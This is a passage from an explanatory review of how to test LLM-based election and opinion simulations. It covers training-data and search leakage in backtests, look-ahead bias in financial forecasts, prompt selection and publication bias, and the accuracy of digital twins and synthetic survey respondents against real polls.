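Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested that precaution on nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. 201 of the questions resolved before any model's training ended, and 276 resolved after every model's training had ended. The researchers told each model to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores.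 It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models retain more about heavily covered events. Elections are therefore among the worst subjects for this kind of backtest.

Metaculus users did about as well on the later questions as on the early ones, scoring 0.243 and 0.232, so greater difficulty doesn't seem to explain why the models' average score worsened from 0.11 to 0.24. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered most of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training text ended in September, scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on questions from after both models' training text ended.

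Reading the models' reasoning rarely exposed the leak. Over 98% of the explanations contained no facts the models were supposed not to know, yet the advantage on old questions persisted. It was larger for models trained to reason at length (a gap of 0.086) than for the others (0.064). In one case where the leak was visible, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023. It listed parliamentary ratifications it was supposed not to know about and answered 100%. On a similar question about a space agreement in June 2025, it based its estimate on the rate of past signings and answered 67%, and no country signed.

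Telling a persona that it lives in October 2024 is another form of the same instruction. Giving it newspapers from that period doesn't remove what the model learned in training. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 studies, describes the same weakness in trading programs.

It is safer to test a model only on events after its training ended, but published cutoff dates are approximate. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 did not give the date when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year until Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November. It then gave the correct date, November 15. This might have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. The researchers recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, since training must have ended by then. Even then, a company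 can add recent facts to the standing instructions that accompany every conversation.

### Later pages in old search results

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer, and in a backtest they restrict the search to pages from before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this restriction works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They used the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo to collect roughly 100 pages for each of about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, then had a language model grade every page for information from after the question opened.

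| Questions with at least one page that... | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| contained a strong clue from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
| gave the answer outright | 41% | 55% |

Some publishers update a page without changing its date. A missile-tracking site first published in 2017 listed North Korean launches up to 2023. A 2016 story had a newer sidebar that linked to news of a December 2023 launch. Some pages carried the wrong date. A page can also leak an answer by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war shows that none had begun by 2024.

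El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect of leaks on 93 questions for which at least one page gave the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.108 with the leaking pages and 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as the 0.244 it got without search. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread some pages the same way both times, though its grades mostly agreed with those of human checkers.

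Stricter filters help keep out later facts. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a filter that checks the dates of the facts on a page rather than the page's own date, and an audit found later facts in 1.37% of the results the filter kept. If these leaks were spread at random, a forecaster that read 20 results per question would still see at least one later fact on about 24% of questions, though that fact might be irrelevant to the answer.

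Filtering search results by date doesn't remove the influence of later events on their ranking. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching stored copies of the web from the right date. Paleka and colleagues add that the search method itself should contain no later knowledge, though this may make the search results worse.

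### Questions that give away their answers

The choice of questions in a backtest can leak their outcomes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the answer now. The answer must be yes, because a "no" could not yet be certain in 2035. Similarly, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021 but not in a backtest run in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only her death could have settled the question by 2025. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction.

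Writing questions from news reports after the event creates a different bias, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand. Simple classifiers used such patterns to answer over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly. Researchers can avoid this bias by including only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Election simulations have a milder version of the problem when they replay only famous contests, which are often famous because the result was a surprise.

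### Look-ahead bias in financial backtests

Finance researchers have studied leakage longest, and they call it look-ahead bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) give a vivid recent example in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave the model Llama-3.3-70B the name Kodak, its ticker symbol and the date July 29, 2020, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model gave a 99.99% probability of a rise. Kodak had announced a $765 million government loan the day before, and its shares rose by about 318%. A researcher who showed the model the loan headline and got a "good news" verdict would have learned little about its judgment, because the model may have been recalling the price rise.

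Gao and colleagues turned this into a test. For each company and date, they ask the model without any news whether the price went up or down, and allow it to answer "unknown". The probability it puts on "up" and "down" together,

$$\text{LAP} = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}},$$

measures how far the model thinks it remembers the day. The average was well above zero for years in the training text and fell almost to zero once the dates passed the model's cutoff of December 2023. They then checked whether the model's readings of headlines predicted returns better on the days it remembered. They did. A reading one step more favorable went with a next-day return 0.21% higher, and a typical increase in recall added another 0.067 percentage points, about a third as much again. In 2024, after the cutoff, this extra accuracy disappeared. A similar check would suit simulated electorates: ask the model,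 with no personas and no polls, who won the seat.

Other researchers try to remove the bias instead of measuring it. Hiding company names and dates removes some cues but leaves others. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, find a prompt that draws out a model's memories and then weaken the influence of those memories on its answers. In a narrow backtest on only five very large, famous companies, this cut one model's average return by 67%, while results for 2025 changed little for the three larger models they tested.

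The cleanest remedy is to use a model trained only on data from before the events it forecasts. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only web pages collected by that year. Later edits to those pages can't leak into the models, because the collected copies predate them. Each model then judged headlines from the following year. A portfolio that bought on good news and sold on bad earned a Sharpe ratio (average return relative to volatility) of 3.20. When the 2024 model judged the headlines from all the years, including years covered by its training data, the ratio rose to 3.65.

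So look-ahead bias inflated the result, but most of the predictive power remained without it. Trading agents that make their own decisions seem to lose much more. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that their Sharpe ratios fall by 51% to 62% after the model's cutoff, and *Profit Mirage* (2025) found that the returns of several popular agents vanished. Memory probably helps a model less when it labels a headline as good or bad than when it chooses trades in well-known companies. Simulating an election is more like choosing those trades, since the outcome is a single famous fact.

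The fixed-date models built by Yan and colleagues have 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which makes them far weaker than the models companies use to simulate voters. They are better suited to measuring the bias than to replacing GPT or Claude.

A backtest that sorts news only by date can leak future information to the agent. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) gives the example of a headline published five minutes after the stock market closes. An agent could first trade on it when the market opens the next morning, but the backtest would let the agent buy at a price from before the news.

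### Choosing the winner afterwards

A forecast free of leakage can still look better than it is if someone picked it after seeing the results. Simulations are especially prone to this because they have many adjustable parts. Anthis and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt can produce large changes in the output.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on 100 past questions and compares each with market prices. No prompt is truly better or worse than the market, and the differences in Brier score have a standard deviation of 0.1 per question, so the average difference over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.01. If the prompts' average differences are independent, the best of the 20 will beat the market by about 0.019 on average, and there is a 40% chance that at least one will beat it by a statistically significant margin. Similar prompts tend to do well or badly on the same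 questions, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

The remedy is to count the attempts and correct for them. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of variants tried, which here gives 0.25%. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a trading system that records every strategy it tries and lowers the reported result accordingly. A researcher can also use one set of questions to choose the prompt and report its score only on another set.

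Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, warn of "results shopping" in campaigns, where a party faction reruns a cheap simulation until it supports what the faction already wanted. The cost of human focus groups limits how often anyone can repeat them.

Publication also favors successful forecasts. If 32 firms each called five even races by tossing a coin, on average one would get all five right, and people would remember that firm's press release. Nobody can correct for this without knowing about the other 31. Anthis and colleagues therefore want researchers to register their simulated predictions publicly before anyone collects the human data. When they wrote, they had not seen anyone do this.

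A ranking of many forecasters can even reward recklessness. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that has to forecast American policy for 2025 from a date before the 2024 election. If the election is a toss-up, and ten policies will all be adopted if the Republicans win and none otherwise, an honest forecaster gives each policy a 50% chance and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A forecaster that treats a Republican victory as certain scores either a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1. Its expected score of 0.5 is twice as bad, but it has a 50% chance of ranking first.

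### Lifelike behavior and changing models

Simulated people can give reasons, argue, and change their minds in fluent prose and still produce an inaccurate forecast. Anthis and colleagues call one version of this problem alienness, where the output resembles human behavior on the surface but the process behind it isn't human. In personality tests, for instance, models reproduced the broad patterns but did poorly on individual questions, and their traits were more strongly linked to one another than people's are. A simulation that reproduces today's pattern through a process unlike the human one may fail when conditions change, which is when a forecast is most useful.

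*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that the amount of validation should depend on the claim. Using a simulation to show that a rumor could spread through a network requires less evidence than using one to predict that the rumor will reach 30% of voters by Friday. That prediction can be tested only against the share measured on Friday.

Good results may also come from a model that has since been replaced. Companies replace their models several times a year, and a newer model isn't always a better forecaster. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave several models the same questions from the prediction market Polymarket, about 1,500 of which resolved after June 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1, a small but statistically significant difference. Leakage can't explain this, because the newer model was trained on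 later text, so leakage could only have helped it. Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 differed by 0.004, too little to distinguish from chance.

These were direct model forecasts, without simulated people, but a population of personas depends just as much on the underlying model. A track record from one model version therefore can't simply be applied to its replacement. The old test questions also can't fairly test the new version, because its later training text may contain the answers. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that leading models did not reliably give the same output for identical inputs, so even with a frozen version, a forecaster should save the answers as well as the program that produced them.

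### Are simulated polls polls?

In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, citing findings from Aaru. It did not mention that the respondents were language models. At about the same time, an American polling firm added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 real respondents.

The election forecaster Nate Silver and a colleague object to calling these simulations polls, because a poll collects new information about what people think, while a simulation only predicts what a poll would find. That makes it a model, much like the statistical models Silver uses to estimate opinion in states with few polls. Silver adds that if AI makes this kind of inference cheaper, original data become more valuable by comparison. If young Black men who voted for Trump change their minds, for example, a campaign that interviews them can find out, but one that infers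 their views from past patterns will probably miss the change.

Modern polls also involve a good deal of modeling. Pollsters weight their samples and estimate who will vote, and these choices can move the result by several points. But the weights are applied to answers that real people gave. Ben Warner, a co-founder of the simulation company Electric Twin, accepts this distinction and says polls and simulations are tools for different jobs, like a hammer and a saw. He also says that failures by academics do not show that a better-funded system must fail. That is fair, but companies would then have to show that their systems work by publishing forecasts that others can check.

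A simulation can forecast well without being a poll, as some election models do. Whether it is a poll matters more for how to test it. Silver's point about changing minds suggests using questions on which opinion moved after the model's training ended, and checking whether the simulation comes closer to the new figure than the last poll taken before the change. A simulator that only repeats established opinion would do well on stable questions but fail this test.

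### When critics and defenders would use them

Novelli and colleagues propose conditions for when a political party may rely on simulated voters. Their conditions are for focus groups, which are small moderated discussions, but they carry over fairly well to forecasts of vote shares. Their first concern is the party's purpose. If the party wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue together, they rule out simulation, because agents tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority views. If the party wants to compare a few slogans, whether it may use simulation depends on how serious a mistake would be and how closely the simulated voters are based on data about real ones.

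| Cost of an error | Example | Least that Novelli and colleagues would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal brainstorming | Invented personas |
| Moderate and reversible | Scheduling, drafting answers to common questions | Personas built from real data, with a check against real people |
| High | Paid advertising, targeting of voters | The same check, plus live evidence before the party acts |

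Novelli, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), said that whether to enter an alliance is too serious a decision for a simulated group. The paper also says that parties should never present simulated findings to the public as real opinion, and that simulations often become unreliable after a scandal or a change of leader.

These rules are based on prudence, not measurements. Novelli and colleagues did not test whether better-grounded personas lead to fewer bad decisions, and Taday Morocho and colleagues found that adding attributes to personas did not reliably improve their answers. The warning about volatile periods is a particular problem for forecasters, because they have little need for a simulation when nothing changes and last month's poll is already a good forecast.

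Anthis and colleagues are more hopeful. They think researchers can fix the known faults, including too little variety among simulated answers, with richer descriptions of people, further training on social-science data and better models. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration, much as Horton and colleagues do. They think only testing will settle what language models can and can't do. The most ambitious use is predicting the effects of policies that nobody could try out on real people. For this, they suggest checking the parts of a simulation that researchers can compare with human studies.

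The two camps disagree mainly about how soon the evidence will arrive. Anthis and colleagues, who defend the use of simulated people, expect that as companies train models more heavily to be assistants, asking a model to predict people's answers as an expert will work better than having it play those people. If they are right, the personas may be unnecessary.

### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test starts with a forecast that nobody can change later. Before the outcome exists, the forecaster deposits the setup with a third party that records the date. The setup includes the personas, prompts, news sources, model version, number of runs and the rule for turning a simulated vote share into a probability. The forecaster also lists every question in the test and publishes all the scores, including those of any variants that did worse. Without the list, a forecaster could report 20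 successes and leave out 40 failures without readers knowing.

Rival forecasts have to be made at the same time as the simulated one. A market price on the eve of an election reflects weeks of news that a simulation from early October could not have used. For an election, the rivals should include a polling average or poll-based model, a market price, and a direct forecast from the language model used in the simulation, given the same information.

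If the simulation can search the web, it may find the market price and copy it, which would match the market's accuracy without adding any information. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every system the crowd's forecast openly and scoring each system on how much it improves that forecast. This standard is hard to meet but useful, because a simulation that is less accurate than the market can still improve the market's forecast. In Sethi's data from 2020, the average of a model and a market was more accurate than either alone.

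The test also needs enough events. Suppose a simulation's true advantage over the market is 0.015 in Brier score, and the difference between their squared errors varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1. Such a spread is easy to get. If the simulation says 55% and the market 45%, the simulation's squared error is 0.1 lower when the event happens and 0.1 higher when it doesn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of size $\delta$, using the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm in either direction, a researcher needs

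$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

questions, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Here $n = (2.8 \times 0.1 / 0.015)^2$, or about 350.

| True advantage in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.030 | About 90 |
| 0.015 | About 350 |
| 0.009 | About 970 |
| 0.005 | About 3,140 |

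The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the advantage, so detecting an advantage half as large takes four times as many questions. If the two forecasters disagree more sharply and the standard deviation is 0.2, detecting an advantage of 0.015 takes about 1,400 questions.

The formula assumes independent questions, but races on the same day are not independent. If the simulation missed a national swing, its forecasts would be worse in many states at once. By the same rule used for correlated agents, a correlation of just 0.05 between the differences means that 35 Senate races provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. Collecting the equivalent of 350 independent races would then take 27 elections, or more than 50 years. A live test on one year's Senate races can show that a simulator is badly overconfident, but it can't establish a small advantage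 over a market. A company could gather 350 fairly independent results much sooner by asking questions on many unrelated subjects, such as product launches, local referendums and consumer surveys, although success on those would not show that the simulator can forecast a Senate race.

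## Survey tests of simulated respondents

The easiest way to check a simulated population is to ask it questions that real people have already answered. A simulation can get the overall percentages right but get the answers of particular groups or individuals wrong. For example, if 60% of men and 40% of women support a policy, a simulation that swaps the two figures still reports the correct total of 50%, assuming equal numbers of men and women. Researchers therefore also compare the gaps between groups and the spread of answers within each group. If they have built digital twins, they can compare each twin's answers with those of the real person.

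### Early comparisons

The silicon samples of Argyle and colleagues came close on vote shares and also predicted individual votes well. *AI-generated survey data*, a summary of this literature, gives correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and reported votes, but notes that the method failed for independents. Most of the other votes were easy to predict because the backstories included the voter's party. Suppose 90% of participants lean towards a party and 95% of those vote for it. Predicting that they all vote for their party, and tossing a coin for everyone else, would get about 90% of the votes right without a language model.

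*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put nearly 1,500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine language models without giving them a persona, and compared their answers with those of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. Every group's answers were closer to the general public's than any model's were. Training on human feedback, which companies use to make models more helpful, made the match worse. One model trained this way gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Telling the models to answer as members of a particular group did not remove the mismatch.

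Bisbee and colleagues (2024) tested whether simulated answers could support the analyses that political scientists run on surveys. They had ChatGPT adopt personas with demographic and political traits and rate social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The simulated ratings varied much less than real ones. The researchers then estimated how each trait was related to warmth towards each group. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), 48% of these estimates differed significantly from those based on real people, and 32% of those that differed had the opposite sign, so about 15% of all the estimates had the wrong sign. Such an error could, for example, show older people liking a group more than younger people do when they actually like it less. The same prompt also gave significantly different results over three months.

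### Twins and the consistency of real people

These early simulations used only a few facts about each person. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) instead used interviews with 1,052 Americans, each of whom talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games. To simulate each participant, the researchers put the person's interview transcript in a prompt and had GPT-4o answer the same questions as if it were that person.

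Two weeks later, the participants answered the questions again. On the General Social Survey, they repeated their earlier answers about 81% of the time. The twins matched people's answers about 69% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the second figure by the first:

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{twin's agreement with the person}}{\text{person's agreement with themselves}} = \frac{0.69}{0.81} \approx 0.85$$

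Because of this adjustment, a twin that gets about three answers in ten wrong is called 85% accurate. It has a sensible purpose, because some people answer carelessly or change their minds, and no twin could be expected to predict that. But dividing by a number below one always raises the score, and the result is easy to mistake for the share of correct answers.

People's own consistency is not an upper limit on accuracy either. If everyone answers a yes-or-no question afresh each time, with an 80% chance of saying yes, two answers from the same person agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A program that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 118% (80/68), even though it uses no information about individuals.

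The score also needs a baseline. If 70% of people give the most popular answer to a question, a program that gives that answer for everyone has a normalized accuracy of 0.70/0.81, or 86%. The most useful comparison in Park and colleagues' study is with twins that received only demographic details, which scored 0.71, or about 58% of answers right. The interviews therefore added about 11 percentage points of raw accuracy, but they gave no advantage in the economic games.

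Researchers at Columbia University collected a larger dataset, Twin-2K-500, from about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a later Columbia paper, reports that twins built from these data got 72% of answers right, or 88% after the same division. It also tested such twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The researchers registered their comparisons in advance. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people was only about 0.20.

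A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation in people's answers. Accuracy can still be 72% because twins can match most answers without capturing how people differ. If 80% of people say yes to a question and every twin says yes, the twins are 80% accurate but give no information about who says no. The Columbia twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no personal information. Their answers also varied too little, relied on stereotypes and were more rational than people's. The personal data helped rank people against one another, which may be enough for a company choosing whom to contact, but did little to improve estimates of the average.

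### Pew's twins

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, was well placed to test twins because it surveys the same panel of people repeatedly. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) reports that Pew gave a language model each panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers, then had it complete new questionnaires as that person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly. They were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

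Pew's twins did badly even though they were given real people's earlier answers, which is far more information than most simulated electorates are built with. A lack of personal detail therefore can't fully explain the poor results. Pew has an interest in this finding because its business is interviewing people, but it also had real answers to compare with the twins' answers.

Errors about a group as large as Republicans can easily affect the overall figure. If twins understate Republican support for a policy by 8 points, and Republicans are 45% of the sample, the overall figure will be 3.6 points too low unless errors in other groups offset this.

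A second chapter of the Pew report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. This is a problem for election forecasts because campaigns focus on people who might change their minds, and a simulated group in which 98% of members agree would include very few of them.

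An earlier test by G. Elliott Morris and the survey firm Verasight found that simulated respondents almost never said they didn't know whether they approved of Trump, while about 3% of real respondents did, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The simulations missed the real figures for Trump's approval and for voting intentions by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and on disapproval of Trump it reached 15 points for some groups, such as Black respondents.

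### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Simulated respondents do best on questions that pollsters ask often. Morris, Leff and Enns ran four experiments that copied common industry methods in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* One system, THESEUS, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, its error was as high as 12.8 points. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* lists a 2025 test with a similar pattern, in which the error was about 4 points on one frequently polled question and between 9.8 and 18.2 points on new questions about immigration.

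A language model's training data will include many articles about Trump's approval rating, so a good estimate may come partly from memorized polls. A new question requires more inference. Simulation would also be most useful for new questions, because anyone who wants to know Trump's approval rating can look up a recent poll.

In Morris and colleagues' test, increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. If these are average absolute errors and opinion is evenly split, a random sample of about 35 real people would be as accurate. Bang and colleagues similarly estimated that Claude Fable 5.2, when given no real answers, was equivalent to a sample of 31 people. Newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help either, and some made the answers worse. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* had already found that neither GPT-5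 nor more data about each respondent reliably improved accuracy.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulations fail, but its results agree with those of researchers who have less at stake. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) tested simulated opinion on a range of political issues and found error rates, for individuals and for overall percentages, that they considered too high for practical use. They saw too little improvement from one model to the next to expect further development to solve the problem. In Verasight's test on real elections, simulated vote margins in 14 Senate races in 2026 were less accurate than polling averages.

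### Comparing a simulation with a lookup table

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four language models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. They built the table from half the human respondents and tested it on people from the other half. The questions came from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries.

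| Share of individual answers predicted correctly | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Best language model | 58.9% | 27.7% |
| Worst language model | 49.6% | 17.0% |

On American attitudes, the best model only tied with the table, while a standard statistical model trained on the same traits reached 62.2%. On values around the world, every model was far behind. Giving partial credit for near misses or scoring probabilities instead of single answers did not change this. On the American questions, the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.62 (on Brier's original scale), and the table scored 0.50.

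The models did much better on overall percentages, particularly when Chen and colleagues had each simulated respondent give a probability for every option instead of choosing one. They measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For the American survey, the divergence was 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 with probabilities. An election forecaster may care more about this result than about individual accuracy, since only the total decides who wins.

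The lookup table needs thousands of real answers to the question, and a forecaster with a new question has none. Chen and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that simulated respondents add little where good survey data already exist. They may still be useful where no data exist, although Morris and colleagues' results for unfamiliar questions are discouraging.

A still simpler baseline is the same language model without a persona. Taday Morocho and colleagues found no clear overall gain from adding a persona to this baseline. However, they asked only 31 questions of two small models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B. They also described each person by at most eight traits and collected one reply per persona and question. Their test is good evidence against assuming that a persona helps, but weaker evidence about how personas affect the best current models.

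*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) reports more favorable results. The study generated 189,696 synthetic profiles and compared their answers with a Chilean survey based on a random sample. The simulated answers to questions about trust were more than 90% accurate. Accuracy varied considerably between questions, and the match was closest for people aged 45 to 59. However, if 90% of people distrust political parties, a program that answers "distrust" for everyone will also be 90% accurate.

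### Are differences between groups too large or too small?

Pew found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between groups, and Chen and colleagues agree. But Wang and colleagues found that simulations make groups look too similar. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) reports both errors.

| Test | Information about each simulated respondent | Differences between groups |
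|---|---|---|
| Smith | Demographic profile and earlier answers | Exaggerated |
| Chen and colleagues | Demographic profile | Exaggerated |
| Wang and colleagues | Demographic profile and eight earlier answers | Too small, sometimes reversed |
| Ratto | Demographic persona | Either, depending on the topic |

Some of the disagreement comes from the type of question. Ratto tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to crime, and found that the direction of the error changed with the topic. Chen and colleagues found that the largest exaggerations involved politics. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles but 60% to 69% in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figure was about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% in the simulation.

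Models can misrepresent group differences in circumstances as well as in attitudes. Wang and colleagues found that models preserved group differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. Ratto, however, found that models erased some group differences in circumstances, such as access to services.

The trait that defines the groups may matter as much as the question. Kennedy and colleagues found that models rely heavily on a person's party, whatever the issue, and do much worse for less common combinations such as Black Republicans. In Wang and colleagues' test, the worst errors concerned religion and ethnic origin. If a model's answers depend almost entirely on party, it will exaggerate differences between parties and tend to erase those that cut across party lines. This would explain much of the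 conflict, but not Ratto's finding that models also exaggerated some differences by education, sex and race.

Switching models changes the errors but does not reliably reduce them. Ratto found that two models could misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. In Chen and colleagues' test, larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. The flattening that Wang and colleagues found also persisted in larger models.

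The way researchers collect answers can also exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose a model gives every simulated Democrat a 60% chance of supporting a policy and every simulated Republican a 40% chance. If researchers record only each respondent's most likely answer, support is 100% among Democrats and zero among Republicans, so a 20-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging the probabilities. But this can't fully explain the exaggeration, because Chen and colleagues found it both when they collected single answers and when they collected probabilities.

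Researchers also measure group differences in different ways. Chen and colleagues' main measure is the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups, $\eta^2$:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}$$

Take two equally large groups that rate a politician on a feeling thermometer.

| | Average ratings | Standard deviation within each group | $\eta^2$ |
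|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 and 40 | 25 | 14% |
| Simulation | 55 and 45 | 5 | 50% |

The simulation has halved the gap between the groups but reduced the variation within each group much more. A researcher who compares averages will therefore correctly report that it makes the groups too similar, while one who uses $\eta^2$ will correctly report that it exaggerates the importance of group membership. This situation is probably common, since *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) also reports that simulated answers cover too narrow a range. But it does not explain Chen and colleagues' result, because they also compared the gaps directly and found that the models inflated them two to four times.

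Wang and colleagues looked for the source of these simulated differences. They kept each person's eight earlier answers in the prompt but replaced the demographic profile with that of a randomly chosen respondent. A prompt might, for example, pair a Republican man's earlier answers with a Democratic woman's profile. They then grouped the simulated answers by the profile in the prompt and by the person's actual traits. The group differences depended more on the profile than on the actual traits. A model can therefore reproduce a well-known gap between the parties by responding to the word "Republican", even if it makes little use of that person's earlier answers.

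Respondents' real demographic profiles added little to predictions of individual answers. For most of the models, a census record or an invented persona improved the overall percentages almost as much as the real profile did. The person's own profile was necessary only for comparisons between groups. Supplying it also reduces privacy. In Wang and colleagues' Pew data, eight earlier answers singled out 18% of respondents, and adding four demographic details raised this to 90%.

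Because the errors go in both directions, a forecaster can't correct them with a rule such as halving every gap. Ratto found that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. For example, suppose 58% of a group supports a policy and the survey average is 52%. If the model's estimate is 70%, it is off by 12 points, while the average is off by 6.

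Errors like these may not show up in the total until the electorate changes. Suppose a party has the support of 60% of younger voters and 40% of older ones, but a simulation puts the figures at 80% and 20%. If the groups are the same size, the party's real and simulated shares are both 50%. If younger people make up only 40% of voters, the party's real share is 48%, but the simulation predicts 44%.

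### Matching an opinion and predicting a change

Most of these tests compare a simulation with a survey taken at one time, and often the survey is old enough for its results to be in the model's training text. Matching current opinion is also a weaker achievement than predicting how it will change. Apart from sampling error, a forecast that repeats last month's poll is wrong only by the amount opinion has moved since. A simulation with the 2.1-point error that Morris and colleagues found for Trump's approval would therefore beat the old poll only if approval had moved by more than about 2 points. A simulation with a 6.7-point error would need a change of almost 7 points.

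The tests described here do not rule out that a simulation that is wrong about the level of support for a policy could still be right about how much that support changes. If it puts support 7 points too low in both March and June, the errors cancel when a researcher subtracts one figure from the other, as they did when Bang and colleagues corrected estimates for subgroups. This works only if the error stays the same, and Bisbee and colleagues found that the same prompt gave different answers within three months. A rise in simulated support between March and June could therefore come from a new version of the model instead of a change in public opinion.

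A researcher can prevent this by keeping the same version of the model and changing only the news in the prompt. The forecast then depends on whether simulated people react to the news as real people do. Morris and colleagues' results with live news are not encouraging, but they were trying to match current opinion, not predict changes in it.

Changes in real opinion are also difficult to measure. If $n$ people answer each of two separate polls and opinion is about evenly split, the standard error of the change is

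$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

With 1,000 people in each poll, the standard error of the difference between two polls is 2.2 points, and the 95% margin of error is 4.4 points. A real 3-point shift could easily go unnoticed, and so could a simulation's success in predicting it. With 5,000 people in each poll, the margin falls to about 2 points, which is small enough to detect the shift. Interviewing the same people twice also helps, because it removes much of the random difference between the two samples.

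## Predicting responses to experiments and policies

A government that plans to pay people to get vaccinated needs to know how many more would do so with the payment than without it. That difference is the payment's treatment effect. A simulation can get the current vaccination rate right and still be wrong about how much the payment would change it.

Policy forecasts are conditional on a policy being adopted, so most are hard to check. Randomized experiments are the closest case that can be tested. Researchers randomly assign people to receive a message, a payment or nothing, and estimate the treatment effect from the difference between the groups' average outcomes. If simulated people respond to changes as real people do, running the same experiment on them should produce similar differences.

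### GPT-4 and 70 survey experiments

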